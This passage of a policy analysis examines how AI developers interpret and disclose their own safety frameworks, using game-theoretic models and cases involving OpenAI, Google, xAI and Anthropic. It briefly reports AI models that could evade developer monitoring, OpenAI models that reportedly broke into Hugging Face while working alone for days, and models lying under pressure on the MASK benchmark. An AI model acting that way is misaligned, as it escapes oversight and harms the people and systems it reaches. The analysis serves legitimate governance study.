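The written threshold is 0.5, but the effective threshold is 0.8. If every hazard level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, models described as "below the threshold" have an average hazard of 0.4, while a reader who took the description literally would expect 0.25.

| Cost of delay *D* | Cost of denial *r* | Effective threshold | Average hazard of models "below the threshold" | Share of those claims that are false |
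|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 30 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 50 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the last row every developer claims to be below the threshold, so the claim carries no information.

Vague wording lowers *r* because a developer can defend a doubtful denial more easily when the threshold is "substantial help to an attacker" than when it is "solves 60% of these tasks". A regulator that knows *D* and *r* can correct for the shift, but few regulators know what a delay would cost a company or how the company interprets its own rules.

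A tougher promise can also produce less delay. Raising *D*, the cost of the pause, from 25 to 40 cuts the share of developers that admit a crossing from 25% to 10%, and the average cost of delay across all models falls from 6.25 to 4. If a pause's cost is proportional to its length, the average delay falls by the same proportion.

Developers could do all of this without consciously lying. They infer the hazard from imperfect tests, and several small judgements, each defensible, could add up to a shift of 0.3.

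### OpenAI and long-range autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The safeguards for that level include protections "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning precautions in case a model that OpenAI's staff use works against its developers' intentions. The framework explains that a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring might undermine all the company's other precautions if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

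On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the safeguards report that its framework describes. A note added that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that this model did.

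The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that both proxy tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

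The critics' reading fits the text better. The column of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework already lists a misalignment safeguards report as OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy in any model that is High in any area. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add almost nothing. Still, OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework links autonomy to the danger that these safeguards address. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but added "probably".

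The finding that the model lacked autonomy is harder to assess. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. The card also reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

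OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. A developer with weak tests can nearly always use such a lack of evidence to conclude that a capability is absent. The framework's list of possible safeguards includes showing that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could have made its case more transparently in a safeguards report instead of arguing that it did not need one.

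The issue returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked alone for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards for autonomous models were now. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High.

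### Google's updated Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to reassessing a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap overstates what the update achieved because it compares Deep Think with the ordinary model, but the increase was still material in any ordinary sense of the word.

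Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

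Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the spokesperson's answer. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the newer model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so Google largely decides where one model ends and the next begins. That card reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels. If the February update was no more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's assurance was correct, but for a week the public had only a spokesperson's statement to rely on.

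Google normally justifies testing at intervals with a "safety buffer". It sets an alert threshold below each critical level and assumes that if one model stays under the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay under the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so this reasoning did not cover them and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a new test. Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without Deep Think, and found that it was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but did not reach the critical level.

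### xAI's limit on lying

xAI chose a number instead of words like "meaningful" and "material". By Gallagher's account, the framework it published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure in a prompt makes a model assert things it otherwise treats as false. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

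xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold. That makes sense only if the figure is the share of lies, like the other two.

Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that 71.9% exceeded it, so the dispute was about which models it applied to. xAI could have exempted coding models when it wrote the framework, a week before the release, and readers would then have known which models the limit covered. The 49% score is weaker evidence of impropriety. A developer might get such a score by training towards the limit, by picking a favourable run, or by chance. A series of models that all scored just under 50% would be more suspicious. The limit is also generous, because a model can meet it while lying in almost half the test.

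### Anthropic's pause commitment and the pressure to deny

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a given capability, the company would put a given safeguard in place or pause. Gallagher considers this the strongest commitment that any frontier developer had made. But shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

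Gallagher objects that Anthropic's legally binding promises lack the detail of its non-binding ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended ending the pause commitment, telling *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change but credited it with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits.

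Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason for the change. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure.

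He was explaining a decision to drop the old policy, so he had a reason to stress its faults. But his account of the pressure is credible because it also casts doubt on Anthropic's earlier assurances, which a company would be reluctant to do. Outsiders cannot easily check his view that the calls were reasonable. Both statements could be true, because a test result often allows several reasonable readings and a company under pressure may choose the most convenient one.

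Karnofsky's account matches the invented example in which the cost of delay is high. Dropping the pause lowers *D*, so Anthropic now has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous. This should make its statements about capabilities more believable, but Anthropic is no longer committed to stopping if it finds that a model is dangerous.

### A crossing that OpenAI admitted

Developers sometimes acknowledge that a model has reached a capability threshold, despite the pressure to deny it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which the model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon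 as its browser opened a file.

This caution slowed OpenAI's model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to Astra and the Hugging Face incident together. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

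Astra seems to have been well past the threshold, and after July a denial would have been unusually risky. Either could explain the admission, so it does not show what OpenAI would do with a borderline model when a denial was less risky. But OpenAI spoke publicly while it was still unsure, earlier than a developer interested only in avoiding delay would have.

OpenAI still decided for itself what the Critical level required. It paused work that fell short of its new security rules but let smaller-scale training continue. It then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

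### Changing the rules openly

A developer that announces a policy change is not being deceptive in Sobel's sense, because readers are left with a correct belief about the policy. Some revision is also desirable. METR notes that frontier safety policies may change as developers learn more about the risks. Google DeepMind (2025) explains on its website what it changed in September 2025 and April 2026. Even Johnston, while accusing OpenAI, described SB 53 as letting a company change its plan "as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

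By this standard, Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is easier to defend than OpenAI's note about autonomy. Anthropic replaced an old promise with a new policy, whereas OpenAI told readers on the day of a release that an existing promise had never meant what many of them thought. If OpenAI had amended the framework a month earlier, critics could have called the new rule weak but could not have accused the company of breaking it.

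Open revision can even inform the public. In the earlier example with *D* = 30, the developer might be able to rewrite its rule publicly and lose 10 in goodwill. It will then deny that a model crosses the threshold only if the hazard is at most 0.6, and will rewrite the rule if the hazard is higher. Models described as "below the threshold" have an average hazard of 0.3, and models that lead to a rewrite average 0.8. The regulator's remaining variance falls from 0.043 to 0.023. However, no developer ever delays a model, because rewriting the rule always harms it less than a delay would. The public therefore gets less protection from the hazard, even though it learns more about it.

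Routine updates weaken this signal because readers cannot tell which changes a dangerous model prompted. Readers may also miss a change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 revision, notes that the revision was the only version Google published without a press release.

An announcement also cannot undo what people did while they believed the old promise. An employee may have joined the company because of it, and a legislator may have decided that stricter law was unnecessary. If the developer expected from the start to drop the promise once it became burdensome, the promise was deceptive even if the later announcement was honest. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. A sceptical reader could therefore have discounted Anthropic's pause commitment well before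 the company withdrew it.

### Does the law reward weak frameworks?

A law that makes developers obey their own frameworks could lead them to promise less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a promise brings a developer goodwill worth 2, but there is a 10% chance that the developer will have to break it and lose reputation worth 10. The expected loss is 1, so the developer makes the promise. If the law adds a penalty of 15, the expected loss rises to 2.5 and the developer leaves the promise out. Developers would drop the promises that are hardest to keep, which may be the ones that protect the public most. But people also trust an enforceable promise more. If that raises the goodwill to 3, the developer still makes the promise.

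OpenAI's conduct gives the argument some support. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company named this document, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under California's law, and wrote that it had designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The upper two tiers for cyberattacks closely follow the *Preparedness Framework*'s definitions of High and Critical, but don't include the specific safeguards attached to those levels there. OpenAI promised more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Because OpenAI decides what is acceptable, an outsider would find it much harder to prove a breach of this promise than of the one Johnston accused it of breaking.

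There are more innocent explanations for having two documents. OpenAI points out that the laws' definitions of catastrophic risk and thresholds of computing power differ from its own. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had excluded from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, so legal duties widened the range of hazards OpenAI addresses. And OpenAI explains how the two documents relate, so a careful reader can tell them apart.

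Fear of fines alone is an unlikely motive, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size. They may worry more about becoming the law's first test case. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is also poor evidence that the law weakens frameworks. The company had already given California a different document, so the law didn't make the commitment burdensome. Kaplan and Karnofsky both attributed the decision to competition.

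The policy analyst Dean Ball has said that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. OpenAI's experience with two of its tests supports this, because a law that set a pass mark on either one would soon have been useless. In July 2025 the company removed tasks from its set of hacking challenges because they had become trivial or failed to test meaningful skills. A year later, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, and OpenAI built a new version from recently disclosed flaws in case the model had seen the old ones in training.

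But Ball's argument is about who should write technical standards, while the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 were about what existing words meant and which models they covered. Someone other than the developer could answer those questions without fixing any test in law. Gallagher draws a comparison with accounting, where a private body of experts writes the rules under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies do not write the standards for their own audits. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

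In the invented example, an outside interpreter or an independent auditor would raise *r* by making a false denial harder to sustain. Rules that applied to every developer would lower *D*, because a developer that delayed would no longer lose the market to rivals that had promised less. With *r* at 300 and *D* at 10, the effective threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.53, close to the developer's published 0.5. But the interpreter or auditor would need experts on frontier models, many of whom work for the companies it would supervise.

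## One disclosure read by regulators, investors and rivals

A system card reaches regulators, investors, customers and rival developers at the same time. Rosenstock notes that one public signal can mean different things to different audiences. A developer usually wants regulators to think its model is safe and investors to think it is powerful. These aims conflict because the capabilities that make a model valuable often make it dangerous too.

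### How a second audience changes what is credible

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who makes a claim that two receivers cannot check. There are two possible states, and each receiver chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. A receiver who hears the claim in private can trust it only if the sender would not lose by telling the truth in either state. In public, the sender must make the same claim to both receivers, so a gain with one can outweigh a loss with the other.

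Suppose a developer's new model is either modest or powerful, and that being powerful makes a model both valuable and hazardous. The regulator wants to restrict powerful models, and investors want to fund them. The table shows what the developer gains from each audience if that audience believes the truth about the model rather than the opposite. The numbers are invented.

| The model is | Gain with the regulator | Gain with investors | Total in public |
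|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Modest | +2 | −1 | +1 |

A developer speaking privately to a regulator would call a powerful model modest to avoid restrictions, and one speaking privately to investors would call a modest model powerful to attract money, so neither audience can believe what it hears. If calling a powerful model modest in public would save a developer 2 in restrictions but lose it 3 in investment, and calling a modest model powerful would gain it 1 in investment but lose it 2 through restrictions, the developer does better by telling the truth in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

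This works only because the stakes depend on how powerful the model is. If restriction always cost 2 and investment was always worth 3, the totals would be +1 and −1, and every developer would claim to have a powerful model. In the table, exaggerating brings in less investment, perhaps because investors would soon notice weak sales.

A disclosure can also stop being credible when a second audience reads it. Suppose a developer may have found a serious flaw in its safeguards. If it had, it would tell the regulator in private, because government specialists could help fix the flaw. But it would have a reason to hide the flaw in a public disclosure, because investors would sell their shares if they heard.

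| The safeguards have | Gain with the regulator | Gain with investors | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| No serious flaw | +1 | +3 | +4 |

A developer with a flaw would deny it in public, so the regulator learns nothing from a denial. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the investors' reaction lowered the developer's payoff by only 1, the developer would admit the flaw in public, and investors would learn something that it would never have told them if they were the only audience.

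In this two-state model, a developer that would be honest with each audience separately is also honest in public, but this can fail in more complicated models. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the sender three possible types and found cases where the sender can convey information in private but can't make a credible claim in public. Battaglini and Makarov ran a laboratory experiment for *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding an audience changed how the sender and the original receiver communicated.

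Even a developer that could make credible public disclosures may prefer to stay vague. Suppose that when the developer reveals nothing, the regulator allows the model because it mainly fears needless restriction, and investors put money in because they mainly fear missing out. In the first table, a developer that reveals nothing then gets 3 instead of 1 if its model is powerful, and 2 instead of 1 if it is modest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who won't reveal which of two candidates will get a promotion, so that both stay with the firm.

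### A warning that also informs a rival

Verified evidence creates a similar problem if competitors can read it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that may find proof that its model is dangerous, a rival that decides whether to speed up its own research, and outside defenders who act on any warning, for example by patching software.

The developer also knows whether its research is advanced, but the rival does not. Only a developer with proof of a hazard can issue a warning. The warning proves that the hazard exists without directly revealing the developer's progress, but it is some evidence of progress because advanced projects find hazards more often. Let *q* be the probability that a developer with proof of a hazard is advanced.

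The developer gets a return from warning, which includes a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, plus any outside reward. Ding writes this return as *b*. It has nothing to do with the bias *b* in the earlier games, so call it *R*. Issuing a warning also costs the developer *k*, for work such as independent validation and removing details that attackers could use. This cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *C*, and only the developer knows it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses *K*_H and a less advanced one loses *K*_L. *K*_H is larger because an advanced developer has a lead to protect. If the rival speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, a developer with proof warns when

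$$k\le R-Kx .$$

For the rival, speeding up is worth *v*_H against an advanced developer and a smaller amount, *v*_L, against a less advanced one. It costs *c*, plus an extra *h* once the hazard is confirmed, because rushing then carries a greater risk of an accident that would hurt the rival as well. After a warning, the rival therefore gains by speeding up only if it believes the developer is advanced with a probability above

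$$u=\frac{c+h-v_L}{v_H-v_L}.$$

Ding assumes that *u* lies between 0 and 1 and that, without any news, the rival would keep to its planned pace. Theorem 1 states that there is then exactly one equilibrium outcome in which developers issue warnings. The rival keeps its pace after silence, and after a warning it speeds up with probability

$$x=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q\le u,\\[2pt] \min\{1,\;R/\bar R\} & \text{if } q>u,\end{cases}\qquad \bar R=K_H+\frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u}.$$

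The rival would conclude from a randomly chosen hazard report that speeding up was worthwhile only if *q* is above *u*. But voluntary warnings are not random, because advanced developers have more to lose and so withhold them more often.

With *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*_H = 2, *K*_L = 1, *R* = 1.4 and *C* = 4, both kinds of developer would report 35% of the hazards they could prove if the rival never reacted. After a warning, the rival would believe with probability 0.6 that the developer was advanced, and would want to speed up. If it always sped up, advanced developers would never warn, since they would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

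The equilibrium lies between these extremes. *R̄* is 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced developer warns if the cost *k* is at most 0.4, which is true for 10% of hazards. A less advanced one warns if *k* is at most 0.9, which is true for 22.5%. The rival's belief after a warning is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.10}{0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.225}=0.4 .$$

This equals *u*, so the rival is indifferent and is willing to speed up half the time. With a cost of 0.6, a less advanced developer would publish evidence that an advanced one would withhold. The hazards the public doesn't hear about therefore come disproportionately from the leading laboratories.

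### Rewards for warning and confidential reports

In Ding's model, a government that rewards warnings gets more of them, but the rival also speeds up more often. To see the effect on accidents, suppose an accident would be a loss of 10 for the developer, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of one by 6 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 10 points. The reduced risk is then worth 0.6 to the developer, and the rest of *R* is an outside reward.

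| Return *R* | Outside reward | Share of hazards reported | Chance the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk per hazard found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6.4% | 21% | −0.25 points |
| 0.84 | 0.24 | 9.0% | 30% | −0.27 points |
| 1.40 | 0.80 | 15.0% | 50% | −0.15 points |
| 1.80 | 1.20 | 19.3% | 64% | +0.08 points |

A small reward makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes them more likely than if nobody could warn at all. The rival's belief after a warning is 0.4 in every row. An official who checked only whether warnings were still accurate and still came from the same mix of developers would not notice that the race had sped up.

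Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident when developers get no outside reward for giving them. A developer will pay to warn, and accept the competition that results, only if it expects the warning to prevent more harm to itself than it causes. Publicity is an outside reward, so the proof does not cover a developer that warns partly to attract customers.

At returns of 1 or less, as in the first two rows, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because developers fear that a rival would take any warning as a sign that they are advanced. Ding considers this equilibrium unlikely to last because a less advanced developer has more to gain from warning, so the rival should infer that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced developer.

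A confidential channel to defenders reduces the problem if the rival can't see who uses it. Suppose that confidential reports reach fewer defenders and cut accident risk by 4 points instead of 6. With the same outside reward of 0.80, a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the developer and a public warning is worth 1.4. Less advanced developers still warn publicly, while advanced ones split their reports between the two channels. The rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. At any higher rate, advanced developers would all report privately, so public warnings would come only from less advanced developers and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The channel raises the share of hazards reported from 15% to 31%, and the reduction in accident risk from 0.15 to about 1.5 points per hazard. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.4.

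A duty to publish every proven hazard would do worse in this example. The rival could no longer discount a warning as selectively published, so its belief would be 0.6 and it would always speed up. That would raise accident risk by 10 points, while defenders would lower it by 6. If developers had to send the same evidence confidentially instead, the risk would fall by 4 points. These figures ignore any effect of the duty on which tests developers run.

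The results rest on different assumptions. Rewards increase both warnings and acceleration if an advanced developer loses more when its rival speeds up and reporting costs follow a fairly well-behaved distribution, which need not be uniform. The rival's belief stays exactly constant only if there is a single threshold for speeding up. If rivals face different costs, a reward raises their belief slightly, though by less than if they did not adjust their pace. Unrewarded warnings are guaranteed to reduce accidents under any distribution of reporting costs, but only if the developer shares the accident risk. A warning could still do net harm if it protected the developer's own customers but led to a race that endangered other people. If the developer's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead of spurring it on.

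### Overstated danger

A developer can also mislead by making its model sound more dangerous than it is. In the basic game, every unit of strictness costs the developer 2*b*. If the rules cover the whole industry and each unit also brings the developer 2*g* by holding back its competitors, its preferred strictness is θ − *b* + *g*, which is above the regulator's choice whenever *g* exceeds *b*.

With *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, the earlier two-message equilibrium reverses. The boundary moves from 0.7 to 0.3, so "high hazard" now covers most models and "low hazard" is the more precise statement. A regulator that still assumed developers understate hazards would respond to "high hazard" with a strictness of 0.85, although the models described that way would have an average hazard of 0.75. Its rules would be too strict by an average of 0.1 across all models. A reader therefore needs to know the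 direction of a developer's bias as well as its size.

Exaggeration may also appeal to investors and customers, who can see danger as a sign of capability. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings can work as advertising even when the risks are real. Verified evidence limits exaggeration but does not prevent it, because a developer can prove one flaw and add predictions that nobody can check. False alarms divert defenders from more urgent repairs and can lead the public to ignore later warnings.

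### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. It said it wanted them to repair important software before such capabilities spread to people who might misuse them, and that it would meanwhile develop safeguards for a wider release.

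Two weeks later, on a podcast, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, a direct competitor, which issued its own warning, about Astra, that August. He had given grave warnings too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These warnings make his accusation look inconsistent, but they don't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

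Outsiders could check parts of the announcement. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For many unrepaired flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. If Anthropic later releases the text, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. Until then, they can't judge whether the flaw it describes is serious.

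Independent tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

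Results from Anthropic's partners also support this, though they are the company's own figures. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. So the announcement was broadly accurate about what the model could do. Its prediction that the consequences of wider access "could be severe" is plausible but much harder to test.

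The company's documents also gave different impressions of the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published the same day, concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, whereas Anthropic limited access mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks, so the two statements are compatible. Still, someone who read only the card's risk summary would have been less worried than someone who read only the announcement. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's choice to limit access anyway is consistent with both genuine concern and a desire for publicity.

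On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The release did not break a promise, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models eventually and would first try new safeguards on a less risky one. But it had also said that defending the world's software might take years, and most of that work remained nine weeks later. Whether the April warning was proportionate depends largely on how well the new safeguards worked.

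The announcement is an imperfect test of Ding's model, because Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside the warning, so rivals could learn about its progress directly. OpenAI expanded its restricted-access programme for cyber defenders a week later, but it had started that programme in February, and giving defenders more access does not mean it sped up its research. Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics is a better example of a rival reacting to news of progress. By its own account, OpenAI began that work within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

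### Telling a sincere warning from promotion

Evidence of sincerity is useful only if a sincere developer would be more likely to produce it than one seeking publicity. Readers learn little from a dramatic warning alone, since both might issue one. Suppose that 60% of sincere developers would delay a profitable release for two months, but only 20% of publicity seekers would. A reader who initially thought the two types equally likely should then be 75% sure that a developer that delayed was sincere.

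Anthropic gave up some sales by delaying general access, though companies can also delay for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Its offer of $100 million in usage credits is weaker evidence, because credits cost a company less than their face value. The offer also resembled a free trial, since Anthropic planned to charge participants for the model after the research preview.

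Anthropic has used warnings about AI in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial built around "hard questions" about AI. The commercial suggests that Anthropic sees some promotional value in such warnings, but it isn't evidence that the April claims were false.

The strongest evidence that AI leaders believe their general warnings comes from people who didn't stand to profit from them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed, and that several employees gave up or risked valuable shares to warn the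 public. This makes it unlikely that companies invented the concern to raise their share prices. But a person who sincerely fears AI can still exaggerate what a particular model can do, and outside tests are better evidence of the model's abilities.

An attempt to shape regulation would show up in the rules a developer supports. A developer seeking an advantage would favour rules that mainly burden its competitors, such as a licence that only the largest companies could afford. A developer worried about the hazard should also accept rules that delay its own models, and should keep supporting them when it falls behind. Many safety rules burden small companies more whatever the developer's motive, so support for one such rule isn't enough to show which motive it has.

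A developer can be sincere and seek influence at the same time. The Glasswing announcement mentioned continuing talks with US officials and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They reportedly wanted to educate members of Congress to influence the laws that would follow. The private planning suggests that their concern was sincere, because people don't usually plan in private for a disaster they invented for publicity.

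Comparing what a developer tells different audiences also helps. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, published in October, devotes about 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that the company had played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal business. Mills compared the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's other statements, so both could be right.

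The filing's length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic stressed danger less in the filing than in its statements to the public, then investors and the public received different accounts of the same hazard. That would also count against the idea that Anthropic stresses danger mainly to attract investors, since the filing was written for them.

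## Legal tests for misleading statements and the penalties behind them

Investors who lose money because of a misleading filing can sue, and regulators who receive a misleading report can often seek a fine. These penalties make exaggeration costly but not impossible. Most safety disclosures therefore fall between cheap talk, which carries no penalty for lying, and evidence that nobody can fake. Kartik studied this intermediate range.

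### How penalties change what developers claim

Suppose that every level of safety *s* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that a developer reports a figure *r* for its model. As in the basic game, the developer wants regulation to be 0.1 less strict than the regulator would choose (*b* = 0.1). A false figure now carries an expected penalty of *k*(*r* − *s*)², so doubling the exaggeration quadruples the expected penalty.

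If all developers exaggerated by the same amount *e*, the regulator would subtract *e* from every figure. A developer considering a slightly higher figure would gain 2*b* for each extra unit of apparent safety and pay 2*ke* for each extra unit of exaggeration. The two balance when

$$e=\frac bk ,$$

which is 0.2 at *k* = 0.5. Kartik's exact solution differs a little, because developers of the most dangerous models have hardly anyone below them to stand apart from, and so exaggerate less:

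$$s=r-\frac bk\left(1-e^{-kr/b}\right),$$

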